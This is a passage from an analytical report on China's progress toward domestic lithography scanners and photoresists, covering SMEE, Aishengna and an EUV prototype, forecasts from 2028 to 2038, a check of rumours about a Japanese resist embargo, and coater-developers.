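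SMEE had a prototype of its 90 nm dry scanner, the SSA600, in 2011. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* says the machine was in mass production by May 2025, but AI Futures Project describes its sales as negligible. Negligible sales fit better with a Chinese chip executive's 2023 statement to the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMEE may have delivered some SSA600s, but there is no good evidence that a fab has relied on them for production.

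A government contract from December 2025 is better evidence of what SMEE can build to order. It is worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) and is for a 248 nm scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm, Tom's Hardware reports. ASML's current immersion machines have an overlay of 2.5 nm. If a fab prints lines 20 nm wide and 20 nm apart in two rounds, placing the second round 2.5 nm off shrinks the narrower gaps to 17.5 nm, while placing it 15 nm off shrinks them to 5 nm. An overlay of 15 nm is adequate for the coarse layers a 248 nm machine prints, but far too poor for multiple patterning.

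SMEE has done much better with simpler machines. Its steppers, which expose one field at a time while the wafer stands still, use 365 nm light and are used mostly for chip packaging. Industry sources told Raaijmakers that the steppers perform at least as well as those of Veeco, the American market leader in this niche. AMIES, the company SMEE set up to take over this business, claimed 500 installed steppers by the end of 2025. Chinese engineers can therefore bring a lithography machine to volume production when the tolerances are loose enough.

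The status of SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, is much less certain. An SMEE shareholder announced a finished 28 nm machine online in December 2023, but the post soon disappeared. Raaijmakers thinks working systems may have gone to SMIC and to research institutes. AI Futures Project believes the machine exists mostly in statements and rumours, and Tom's Hardware says that no fab has ever deployed it. In July 2026, the product list on SMEE's website still did not include it.

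DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 SMEE claimed more than 90% of the key components in its front-end systems, which pattern the chips themselves rather than their packaging, came from Chinese suppliers. SMEE also claimed that the equipment was moving into volume production. The percentage depends heavily on what SMEE counts as a key component. If a scanner has twenty of them and only the lens is foreign, SMEE can truthfully claim 95%, but a lens embargo would still stop it from building any scanners. A high figure for dry scanners would also be little evidence about immersion scanners, which need a better lens and a faster laser.

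### Yuliangsheng's prototype

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022, seems to have overtaken SMEE within three years. It is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner for 28 nm chips. The newspaper compared the scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009. Tom's Hardware wrote that SMIC would keep using ASML machines in the meantime and hoped to use Chinese scanners in production from 2027, after qualification. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines to fabs by the end of 2025, but nobody has officially confirmed this.

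The label "28 nm" is the name of a chip generation, whose finest wires typically have a pitch of about 90 nm. To print them in one exposure, a scanner must resolve a half-pitch of 45 nm. With k1 at 0.28, that takes an aperture of

0.28 × 193 nm / 45 nm ≈ 1.20

A 28 nm scanner could thus use a lens with a numerical aperture well below the 1.35 that ASML and Nikon offer. The difference would matter at 7 nm, because with an aperture of 1.20, halving the pitch of a printed pattern gives 45 nm at best. SMIC could then no longer make its layers with 38 and 40 nm pitches by halving. It would have to quarter the pitch of a coarser pattern, which takes more process steps and creates more chances of error.

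SMIC reportedly believes it can make 7 nm and even 5 nm chips on the same scanners. Tom's Hardware doubts this will work without a dramatic improvement in overlay and precision. The test at SMIC doesn't show who is right, because little is known about its scale or which layers the machine prints. A fab can try out a new scanner on undemanding layers, where a large overlay error does no harm.

### The July 2026 reports on Aishengna

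On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Two people familiar with the matter said that the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT would receive machines by the end of the year. ASML's shares fell 8% that day.

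Reuters identified the company the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion). Both of its shareholders are state-owned. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. According to Reuters, it has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

Only one anonymous source told Reuters the company's name and that the teams had merged. Public records offer some support for the merger, as they list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address. The start of production is somewhat better supported, because The Information had reported it a day earlier. Aishengna, its shareholders, SMEE, Yuliangsheng and the three chipmakers did not respond to Reuters. The Reuters source made fairly modest claims about the scanner, saying that it needed more testing and was far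 from matching ASML's. The programme's existence is therefore quite believable, but the reports contain almost no evidence of how well the machine works.

Reuters wrote that China had begun "mass producing" immersion scanners, but five machines are too few to call mass production. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that building a handful of immersion scanners is very different from building ones fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers.

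Raaijmakers is more sceptical and considers the five machines most likely to be working prototypes that expose only a handful of wafers an hour. One reason is that SMEE struggled even with dry scanners, which are much simpler. Another is that a complete unknown is unlikely to produce a good immersion scanner out of nowhere. The second reason loses most of its force if Aishengna really has absorbed the Yuliangsheng and SMEE teams. The throughput figure is also a guess, but throughput makes an enormous difference to what the programme is worth. If all 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 reached 100 wafers an hour, with the same uptime as ASML's, they would do the work of

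25 × 100 / 330 ≈ 7.6

of ASML's NXT:1980Fi scanners, or about 2% of the roughly 350 advanced scanners already in China. At five wafers an hour, all 25 together would do less than half the work of one.

There has been little firm news since. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five systems. Two days earlier, Reuters had only expected deliveries during the year, and in August Tom's Hardware still described the first units as due. All About Industries concluded that month that public information was not enough to tell whether the scanners met a fab's requirements. Neither Aishengna nor its customers appear to have published qualification results by early December 2026.

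This silence is only weak evidence of trouble, because qualification takes many months and a Chinese fab that succeeded might keep quiet to avoid provoking further export controls. The clearest sign of success would be production wafers from one of the three chipmakers, with figures for throughput and yield. Delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027 would show that Aishengna had enough lenses, lasers and other parts.

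### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China also has a prototype EUV scanner. Potkin reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Reuters, December 2025) that a team of former ASML engineers had completed it in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said that it produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Tom's Hardware says that it had not exposed a wafer. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team made it many times larger than ASML's machines to get more power.

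Much of the machine is foreign. The builders salvaged parts from older ASML scanners and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Two sources told Potkin that the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. If the sources are right, Japan's controls failed to keep these parts out of a secret state project. But obtaining parts for one prototype is much easier than supplying a production line, and a scanner assembled this way doesn't show that China can make the parts itself.

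About 100 recent graduates are working on that second problem. They take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV scanners while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. This work probably helps more with mechanical parts than with optics.

Potkin's sources say the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics. The institute in Changchun got the machine working by bringing EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

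Chinese light sources are also weak. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Less reflective mirrors would compound the shortfall. If Chinese mirrors reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, 0.9% would remain after eleven reflections instead of 2%. A scanner with those mirrors and a 100-watt source would deliver about a fourteenth as much light to the wafer as ASML's, so each exposure would take about fourteen times as long.

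The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce its first working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Commercial production would come later still.

The table shows how far each machine had got by December 2026.

| Machine | Type | Stage reached | Next proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIES (formerly SMEE) steppers | 365 nm, mostly for packaging | Volume production | None for this use |
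| SMEE SSA600 | 193 nm dry, 90 nm chips | Probably delivery, in small numbers | Regular production at a named fab |
| SMEE SSA800 | 193 nm immersion, 28 nm chips | Unclear | A machine that outsiders can confirm |
| Yuliangsheng prototype | 193 nm immersion, 28 nm chips | Delivery to SMIC for tests | Qualification |
| Aishengna scanner | 193 nm immersion, 28 nm chips | Delivery, according to one outlet | Qualification, with overlay and throughput |
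| Shenzhen prototype | EUV | Light | An exposed wafer |

### Forecasts from 2028 to 2038

Forecasts for a Chinese immersion scanner range from 2028 to 2038, partly because the forecasters have different machines in mind. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, and points to a surge in Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers. It considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within ten years.

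AI Futures Project forecasts something harder: large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion scanners. It takes the time the rest of the world needed and adds it to a Chinese starting date. One pair of estimates uses the history of the whole industry. Nikon delivered the first DUV research tool in 1988, ASML shipped its first commercial one in 1991, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips with immersion scanners in 2018. SMEE started in 2002 and had its first 248 nm scanner in 2011:

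2002 + (2018 − 1988) = 2032

2011 + (2018 − 1991) = 2038

The other pair compares individual machines. AI Futures Project judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be roughly level with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML released the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, in 2015, and TSMC's production followed in 2018:

2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033

2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036

The median of the forecast is 2035. The same approach gives 2037 to 2044 for EUV.

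The comparison of machines is more reliable than the industry history. The history's date of 2038 is based on a 248 nm scanner that SMEE soon abandoned, and Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, has since built a more advanced machine. But the comparison relies on press reports about a prototype that no outsider has measured.

UBS rates China's current position lower than AI Futures Project does. If China in 2026 is where ASML was in 2004, the same arithmetic gives a 7 nm machine in 2037 and commercial 7 nm production in 2040. UBS's date is earlier because it is forecasting immersion scanners in general. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004 and the NXT:1950i five years later, so two to five years is close to ASML's own pace. A Chinese fab could well be making 28 nm chips on Chinese scanners in 2030 and still need ASML's scanners for 7 nm.

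Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who is more optimistic about China, predicted in March 2026 that it would have fully Chinese-made DUV scanners and "pre-commercial" EUV scanners by 2030. As AI Futures Project points out, ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so the EUV part of the prediction could come true long before China made useful numbers of chips with EUV. If the DUV part includes 7 nm production, Chinese engineers would have to do in five years what took ASML and TSMC eight to eleven.

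Chinese toolmakers have some advantages in trying to catch up with ASML. They know which approaches worked, they can read ASML's patents, and they have former ASML staff and hundreds of ASML scanners to study. They also have generous state funding and AI tools that can help with software and simulation. But ASML could draw on Zeiss, already a leader in optics, and on TSMC, whose engineers were very good at working out whether a fault came from the scanner or from another step. Chinese toolmakers' optics suppliers and chipmaking customers have less experience. AI also can't do much to shorten the months of wafer runs that reveal a scanner's faults.

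China's own chip industry doesn't seem to expect such speed. In a 2026 journal article, senior academics and executives from companies including the memory maker YMTC proposed that the five-year plan running to 2030 aim for stable 14 nm production and the trial operation of a fully Chinese 7 nm line. They were arguing for more state support and so had reason to sound ambitious, yet they asked only for a trial line at 7 nm. Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese scanners therefore looks more likely in the early to mid-2030s than in 2030, and somewhat more likely then than in 2038.

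Some chips could arrive before AI Futures Project's date, which is for commercial production. SMIC has already accepted high costs and many defects to make 7 nm chips without EUV. If SMIC could not get more ASML machines, it might use a poor Chinese scanner years before a company with other options would.

### Whether fabs would use a good Chinese scanner

@lithos_graphein flatly rejects the date of 2030, for reasons that have as much to do with customers as with technology. Only ASML and Nikon make immersion scanners fit for mass production, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*. Nikon's are good, but ASML had 98.7% of the market in 2024. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* that Nikon sold no immersion scanners in the year to March 2026, although it undercuts ASML on price. If an established company with a good scanner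 can't get into advanced fabs, a newcomer with a worse one seems to have little hope.

Nikon's main difficulty is that fabs already have ASML machines, so a fab that bought a Nikon scanner would need it to print on top of layers from those machines. Nikon's *Semiconductor Lithography Systems* lists an overlay of 2.1 nm or better and a throughput of more than 275 wafers an hour for the NSR-S635E. These figures look competitive, but Nikon measures the overlay between identical Nikon scanners.

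Every scanner distorts its image slightly, and scanners of the same make tend to do so in similar ways. If all of a fab's ASML machines shift the pattern near the edge of each field 3 nm to the left, the layers they print still line up. A scanner with no distortion would print 3 nm away from the layer below and fail the overlay test. The fab can correct for the mismatch, but Raaijmakers says this takes years of calibration and software work, and sees it as one reason Nikon never made much headway.

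Even fabs loyal to ASML may buy from other suppliers when it can't deliver. During the Covid pandemic, ASML could not make enough 365 nm machines, and TSMC placed large orders with Canon. Those machines were for coarse layers that were easy to match, so replacing an ASML immersion scanner would be harder.

Chinese fabs face such a shortage permanently, and the state can put pressure on them as well. Since the end of 2025, new capacity in China has had to use at least 50% domestic equipment. Tom's Hardware concludes that this guarantees the new scanners a customer base. The rule is weaker than that if a fab can meet it with any kind of equipment. Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of global spending on chipmaking tools, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. A fab could spend that whole quarter on ASML scanners and still comply, provided that two-thirds of the rest was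 Chinese:

50% / 75% ≈ 67%

Fabs' purchases so far fit this reading. Domestic suppliers accounted for 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025 but only 18% of their lithography purchases, mostly for older chips and packaging. The SSA600 also failed to reach regular production in more than a decade of state backing. Officials can make a fab accept a scanner, but the fab's engineers won't run valuable wafers on it if they have a better machine.

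A new fab could avoid the matching problem by printing all its critical layers on Chinese scanners, but Aishengna will not have enough machines for that at first. Five scanners shared among three customers is fewer than two each, and even twenty would be fewer than seven each. The first scanners will therefore have to print on top of layers made with ASML machines or be used only for layers where alignment matters less.

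@lithos_graphein concludes that the West should keep selling China some immersion scanners, because a fab that can buy from ASML will not put up with a Chinese newcomer. This argument is convincing for fabs that can still order the NXT:1980Di, but much less so for SMIC's advanced fabs, which export controls already bar from buying new ASML immersion scanners. Those fabs can add 7 nm capacity only with scanners they already own, diverted ones or Chinese ones, so Aishengna has at least one large customer with a strong reason to help it improve.

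## Judging dependence on Japanese photoresists

Even with a perfect scanner, a fab can't print a chip without photoresist, and Chinese fabs buy most of theirs from Japanese companies. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *統合レポート 2026* (2026), the annual report of the largest resist maker (TOK), puts world sales of chipmaking resist at $3.08 billion in 2025, less than ASML took in during an average month of the following spring. Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, gives Chinese purchases as $771 million in 2024, or 28.2% of the world total. That share is consistent with TOK's report, whose growth rate of 12.7% implies a world market of $2.73 billion in 2024.

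### How the acid multiplies the light

The resists for KrF, ArF and most EUV layers are "chemically amplified", meaning that light starts a reaction and an acid continues it. Murashige lists the main ingredients as a polymer resin that forms the solid film, a photoacid generator that releases acid when light strikes it, and a solvent that keeps the mixture liquid while the wafer spins, then evaporates. In a positive resist, the polymer also has side groups that stop the developer from dissolving it.

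After the exposure, the fab bakes the wafer at roughly 100°C. The heat lets each acid molecule cut a side group off the polymer, which makes that spot soluble. The cut doesn't use up the acid, so it moves on to another group and can do this several hundred times. If 1,000 photons release 300 acid molecules and each of them cuts 200 groups, the light has caused

300 × 200 = 60,000

changes in the film. A resist without amplification would need far more light for the same effect, and the scanner would have to slow down to supply it.

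The drawback is that the acid moves a few nanometres during the bake, and some of it ends up in areas that received no light. If acid spreads 4 nm past each edge of a 40 nm line, the line loses a fifth of its width. Resist makers add a little base to neutralise the stray acid, but the resist then needs more light. Murashige describes a trade-off between resolution, sensitivity and line-edge roughness, in which improving one usually worsens another.

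### Why fabs rarely change suppliers

Each acid molecule triggers many reactions, so tiny impurities can spoil a pattern. Engineers discovered in the early 1990s that a fab's air could contain only parts per billion of ammonia-like gases and still neutralise the acid at the surface of the film. Metal impurities can also damage the transistors underneath. One of TOK's goals for 2026 is to detect even smaller traces of metals.

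Every batch also has to behave like the last one. A fab tunes its exposure, bake and etching to a particular resist, and if the polymer chains in the next batch are slightly longer, they dissolve more slowly and the lines come out at a different width. In one newer type of resist, the photoacid generator is attached to the polymer. Murashige says the companies that make ingredients for this type need a separate synthesis vessel for each polymer and each of its building blocks, to keep traces of one out of another. They pay for these vessels while selling only small quantities of each product.

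A supplier needs more than one ArF resist, because logic chips and the two main kinds of memory need different recipes, and different layers of the same chip can too. Huxiu estimates that Japanese companies have accumulated thousands of recipes that fabs have proven in production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*, each new chip generation takes hundreds of test cycles between the resist maker and the fab. JSR, which has about a quarter of the world market, was losing weeks per cycle shipping samples back and forth, so TSMC asked it to build a plant in Taiwan.

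Chinese resist makers have the advantage of being close to their customers, but they still need those customers to lend them scanner time and wafers. A fab has little reason to do so while Japanese resist is available, because the few dollars it might save on resist are trivial next to the value of a ruined wafer.

Incumbents can nevertheless lose this market. Kodak developed photoresists in the United States in the 1950s, and TOK started only in 1962. Murashige calls the Japanese companies latecomers that won through better technology. Huxiu adds that they grew alongside Japan's chip industry, which gave them demanding customers at the right time. Chinese resist makers also have a fast-growing home industry, but its most advanced fabs are several generations behind TSMC's.

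### Market shares by resist class

Fabs sort resists by the wavelength they respond to. G-line and i-line resists, for light of 436 and 365 nm, are the simplest and are used mostly to make power chips, sensors and LEDs. Chinese companies have done best with these resists. Their share of the home market is over 20% according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026) and over 30% according to Huxiu. The Taiwanese site yam News, in *大陸不是南韓* (2026), puts it as high as 60%, but this includes small wafers and less demanding processes on large ones. For the harder processes on 300 mm wafers, it gives 20–25%.

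Estimates for KrF disagree more. Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains* puts the Chinese share at under 5% in 2024, while Huxiu says it rose from under 10% that year to more than 15% in 2025. TrendForce's figure is under 1%. TrendForce may mean China's share of world sales, in which case it is close to the Tom's Hardware estimate. If Chinese makers sell only at home, 1% of the world market equals

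1% / 28.2% ≈ 3.5%

of the Chinese one.

Moving from KrF to dry ArF resists requires a different polymer. KrF resists use polyhydroxystyrene, whose ring-shaped groups let 248 nm light through but absorb 193 nm light. ArF resists use acrylic polymers, so a company that has mastered KrF resin has to start again with another family of chemicals.

ArF immersion resist must also work in contact with the water under the lens. If the photoacid generator leaches into the water, the loss changes the resist's composition and can contaminate the lens. The resist's surface must also repel water to keep the water film intact. This class of resist matters most for AI chips because SMIC uses it repeatedly in multiple patterning. The market research vendor GII expected immersion resist to make up about 32% of the resist market in 2025.

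At the same energy dose, EUV resist receives a fourteenth as many photons as ArF resist, because each EUV photon carries 14 times the energy. Chance gaps between the photons cause defects. Three Japanese companies, JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu Chemical, make nearly 85% of the world's EUV resist by volume, according to Tom's Hardware. Digital Today, a Korean news site, puts their share at about 90%. Chinese fabs don't need this resist yet, and without EUV scanners Chinese chemists have nowhere to test it at scale.

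| Resist class | Japanese share of the world market | Chinese share of the home market |
|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | TOK alone: 25% | 20–30%, higher on small wafers |
| KrF | TOK alone: 33% | Under 5% to over 15% |
| Dry ArF | TOK alone: 14%, including immersion | Under 5% |
| ArF immersion | Most of it, across several companies | About 1% |
| EUV | 85–95% | None in production |

The market shares in TOK's report are for 2025, by volume, and come from the market researcher Fuji Chimera Research Institute. The estimate of about 1% for immersion resist is based on a Chinese supplier's sales, discussed below.

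Published figures for Japan's share of the photoresist market range from about 70% to over 90%, mostly because sources count different things. TrendForce's "over 70%" covers four companies (JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm). Tom's Hardware gives about 80% for all Japanese suppliers, which adds Sumitomo Chemical and others. Figures of 90% or more cover only "high-end" resist, which usually means ArF and EUV.

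The choice between value and volume can shift the total just as much. Suppose Japan sells 60% of a cheap resist and 90% of one that costs five times as much, and fabs use equal amounts of both. Its share is 75% by volume, but by value it is

(1 × 60% + 5 × 90%) / 6 = 85%

The year also matters. The forecast TOK cites has EUV photoresists growing 28% a year until 2031 and g-line and i-line photoresists growing only 4%, so Japan's share by value will tend to rise even if no fab changes supplier.

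Some published shares are wrong. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, as quoted in TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), gives Shin-Etsu and TOK together about 80% of the global market. TOK has 26.1%, so Shin-Etsu would need more than half. But Tom's Hardware ranks Shin-Etsu third, behind JSR, which has a quarter of the market.

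The United States and South Korea also supply photoresists. DuPont, an American company, is one of the five large suppliers, but switching to it would give a Chinese fab little protection from export controls. South Korea is more promising. It invested heavily in resists after Japan restricted exports to it in 2019, and Huxiu says that Dongjin Semichem's products are now in Samsung's supply chain. A Chinese fab could turn to Dongjin if Japan cut it off, but it would still have to qualify the Korean resist layer by layer.

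### What Chinese resist makers actually sell

Red Avenue New Materials has made the most progress, through its subsidiary Beijing Kehua. According to Huxiu, Kehua sells KrF resist in volume to several Chinese fabs and is running trials at a new Shanghai site with a capacity in the thousands of tonnes. Yam News reports that Kehua's KrF resist costs 35% less than the Japanese equivalent and that the company has long-term contracts worth hundreds of millions of yuan. Kehua is still developing ArF resist.

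Nata Opto-electronic is the leading Chinese supplier of ArF resist. By 2025 it had six ArF products that had passed customers' tests and gone on sale, and Huxiu calls it the only Chinese company selling 28 nm immersion resist in commercial batches. "Batches" sounds more impressive than the revenue, which was a little over 20 million yuan ($2.9 million) for all its resists in 2025. If immersion resist has the same 32% share of spending in China as in the world, the Chinese market for it was worth

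0.32 × $771 million ≈ $247 million

in 2024. Even if immersion resist accounted for all of Nata's resist sales, its share would be

$2.9 million / $247 million ≈ 1.2%

The true share is probably lower, because some of the sales must be dry resist and the market has grown since 2024. This calculation agrees well with Tom's Hardware's estimate of under 1% for all ArF resist in 2024. So Nata has passed qualification for some products but does not yet sell them in large volumes.

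Nata isn't short of factory space. It says it can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, enough for about 25 million coatings if a fab uses 2 millilitres for each. At the 34 immersion steps that ASML forecast for a 7 nm chip, that would cover more than 700,000 wafers a year. Spread over 50 tonnes, Nata's revenue would be 400 yuan ($58) per kilogram. Advanced resist normally costs many times that, so most of the capacity is probably idle while fabs test the product.

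Xuzhou B&C's progress is harder to judge. Its chairman says that its KrF and ArF resists have passed verification at leading contract chipmakers and are beginning to scale up. Huxiu names SMIC and the memory maker YMTC as customers for the ArF products. But the company also says it aims to mass-produce several core materials for advanced chips within the next five years, and Tom's Hardware reports that analysts find even this optimistic. It publishes no sales figures comparable to Nata's. Most likely, Xuzhou B&C has qualified its products for less demanding layers and has only samples for the most demanding ones, including the 14 nm immersion resist that it claimed as a breakthrough in 2024.

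Hubei Dinglong is at an earlier stage. Its first orders for KrF and ArF photoresists came from two Chinese fabs and were worth just over 1 million yuan ($137,000).

A resist approved for 28 nm may not work at 7 nm. SMIC prints some layers of its newest process close to an immersion scanner's limit, where the image has less contrast and stray acid does more harm. No Chinese company has published evidence that a fab uses its resist for those layers.

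### The 40% target and imported ingredients

According to TrendForce, China aims to supply 40% of its own resist by 2026, up from about 10% in 2024. The target is less official than it sounds, because TrendForce took it from Asia Times, which was quoting a Zhejiang columnist with the pen name Kong Yiji.

The goal also looks out of reach, at least by value. If Chinese companies supply 1% of immersion resist and immersion is 32% of spending, they would need

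(40% − 0.32 × 1%) / 0.68 ≈ 58%

of everything else. Huxiu's estimates, among the more generous ones, are only a little over 15% for KrF and 30% for g-line and i-line. A total measured by volume would come closer, because the cheap resists would count for more. It could rise a long way without a single litre of Chinese resist going into a 7 nm chip.

A Chinese resist may also depend on imported ingredients. Yam News says that China still imports the acrylic resins and high-end photoacid generators for ArF resist, though Kehua makes all its own KrF resins. But Xuzhou B&C says it makes its own polymer building blocks, resins and photoacid generators, and Dinglong says its whole production process is domestic. These claims could all be true, since a few companies can make their own ingredients while the industry as a whole imports them. But they don't show whether the Chinese ingredients are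 good enough to make immersion resist in large quantities.

Xuzhou B&C became a supplier to JSR in 2012, so it can meet a leading Japanese company's standards for some materials. A Japanese ban on ingredients as well as finished resist could stop both resist imports and other Chinese resist makers' production of replacements. Mitsubishi Chemical's Lithomax, for example, is a raw material for resists.

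### Shelf life and the 2021 shortage

Resist ages even in cold storage. The photoacid generator slowly breaks down, and the polymer can form particles that later show up as defects. Commercial Times puts the shelf life of high-end resist at three to six months. Another pseudonymous columnist, quoted by Asia Times, says six to twelve months. Neither figure comes from a manufacturer, and shelf life may vary a good deal between recipes.

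Shelf life limits how much resist a fab can store. If the fab uses its oldest bottles first, each bottle in a four-month stock waits four months before use, so the largest stock it can maintain equals the shelf life left on delivery. If shipping and customs take a month, that is two to five months of supply on the first estimate and five to eleven on the second. A fab could test expired resist and use it on coarse layers, but using it on the finest ones would be risky.

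In 2021, Shin-Etsu halted some deliveries to China, citing production constraints. TrendForce repeats a report that this cut SMIC's "efficiency" by around 20%. The number again comes from Kong Yiji, who doesn't say what efficiency means or how long the fall lasted. SMIC's quarterly results show its fabs running at close to full capacity throughout 2021, which rules out a company-wide drop of 20% lasting a whole quarter, but not a short disruption on some production lines.

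In 2021, a problem at Shin-Etsu's own plant left Chinese customers short of photoresist without any order from Tokyo. Disruptions further up the supply chain can also cause shortages. In March 2026, the Iran crisis cut supplies of naphtha, an oil product that chemical companies turn into ingredients for resist, although a chip industry official said that production had not yet suffered much.

### Checking the rumours of a Japanese halt

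Around 18 November 2025, during a dispute over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, claims spread on Chinese social media that Japan had stopped shipping resist to China. The claims named Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical. Asia Times pointed out that Canon and Nikon don't make resist, and traced the story to stock speculators. Speculators stood to gain, as Red Avenue's shares rose 14.1% and Nata's 11.1% between 19 and 24 November.

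The story became more dramatic as it spread. On 1 December, Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* told Korean readers that Japan had "effectively halted" shipments. Huxiu reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, denied this two days later. Commercial Times had meanwhile reported that Shin-Etsu and TOK had paused ArF shipments to certain fabs, but its industry sources also gave a more mundane explanation, that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had limited supplies to smaller Chinese customers.

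A more detailed version appeared in late June 2026 and spread through July. According to this version, TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm were refusing all new Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist and withdrawing their engineers from Chinese fabs. One post claimed that imports of chip-grade resist from Japan had fallen 95% in the first quarter, to 111.3 tonnes.

Huxiu checked this against Chinese customs data. Imports of resist from Japan were 1,622 tonnes in January, 1,495 in February, 1,958 in March, 1,910 in April and 1,939 in May. They totaled 8,924 tonnes and did not collapse in any month. Yam News also found no fall, but it gives 21,100 tonnes for the same five months. At the rate Huxiu reports, imports would total about 21,400 tonnes over a full year, so Yam News may have mistaken an annual total for a five-month one.

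The customs data disprove a general halt, but they can't disprove a halt in ArF resist alone, because they don't list it separately. Suppose all of the roughly 350 advanced scanners in China ran at 330 wafers an hour without ever stopping, and each wafer took 2 millilitres of resist:

350 × 330 × 8,760 hours × 2 ml ≈ 2,000 tonnes a year

That is about 170 tonnes a month, and real consumption must be well below it. Total imports rose by 463 tonnes between February and March, so normal monthly variation could easily hide a complete loss of immersion resist. The data also exclude any resist that TOK and Shin-Etsu ship to China from their plants in Taiwan.

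Company accounts might also not reveal a halt in immersion resist sales to China. TOK's half-year filing of August 2026 shows sales up 25.1% and reports no new business risks or important changes to existing ones. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of all Chinese resist sales, but growth elsewhere could hide the loss of immersion resist sales alone. TOK has only 14.4% of the ArF market, and its immersion resist sales to China are probably worth around $40 million a year, or 2–3% of its revenue. The statement on risks is better evidence than the sales figure, since TOK would have had reason to warn investors about a halt.

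Yam News argues that Japan has imposed a selective embargo. Citing a Chinese finance blog, it says that Japan put ArF and EUV resist under case-by-case licensing in November 2025, with reviews of up to 90 days, and that new ArF orders then fell almost to zero. Huxiu says that Japan has never included resist in its export bans. Licensing is not a ban, so both could be right. Yam News names the rule it says Japan amended, the Export Trade Control Order, and adds that TOK and other companies lengthened reviews for i-line and KrF resist in December. But it quotes no Japanese official or company, and it names no fab that lost its ArF supply. A complete stop to new ArF orders is also unlikely. Given the resist's shelf life, fabs would have been running out by June 2026, and SMIC would have struggled to hide the effect on its output.

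An unannounced slowdown is harder to rule out. Japanese officials could delay paperwork, and they have a direct channel to JSR, a major supplier, because a government-backed fund bought it in 2024. Longer delivery times for a few fabs would barely show up in public data.

Beijing doesn't act as if its fabs were about to run out of photoresist. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, another chipmaking chemical, in an anti-dumping case that affects Shin-Etsu and other companies. If Beijing had feared an imminent photoresist embargo, it would probably have chosen a different target, or at least a different time.

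## Checking the coating machines, masks and inspection tools around the scanner

Besides a scanner and resist, a fab needs a coater-developer to apply and develop the resist, a mask for every layer, and instruments to measure the result. Japanese companies are strong in all three, and they have almost no foreign competition in coater-developers.

### How the coater-developer keeps pace

The coater-developer, or track, stands beside the scanner, and robots pass each wafer back and forth between them. The track usually applies an anti-reflective layer before the resist. The resist film's thickness depends on the resist's viscosity and is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the spin speed, so spinning the wafer 1% too fast makes the film about 0.5% thinner.

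Thickness matters because some light reflects from the bottom of the film and interferes with the light coming in. As the film gets thicker, the dose it absorbs rises and falls in a regular cycle. For a resist with a refractive index of 1.7, one cycle is

193 nm / (2 × 1.7) ≈ 57 nm

An error of a few nanometres in the film's thickness can change the width of the printed lines, although the anti-reflective layer weakens the effect. The fab also has to choose the right thickness. Patel (2021) explains in *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* that a thin film lets the scanner expose wafers faster but may not survive etching, while a thick one slows the scanner and makes the pattern more likely to collapse.

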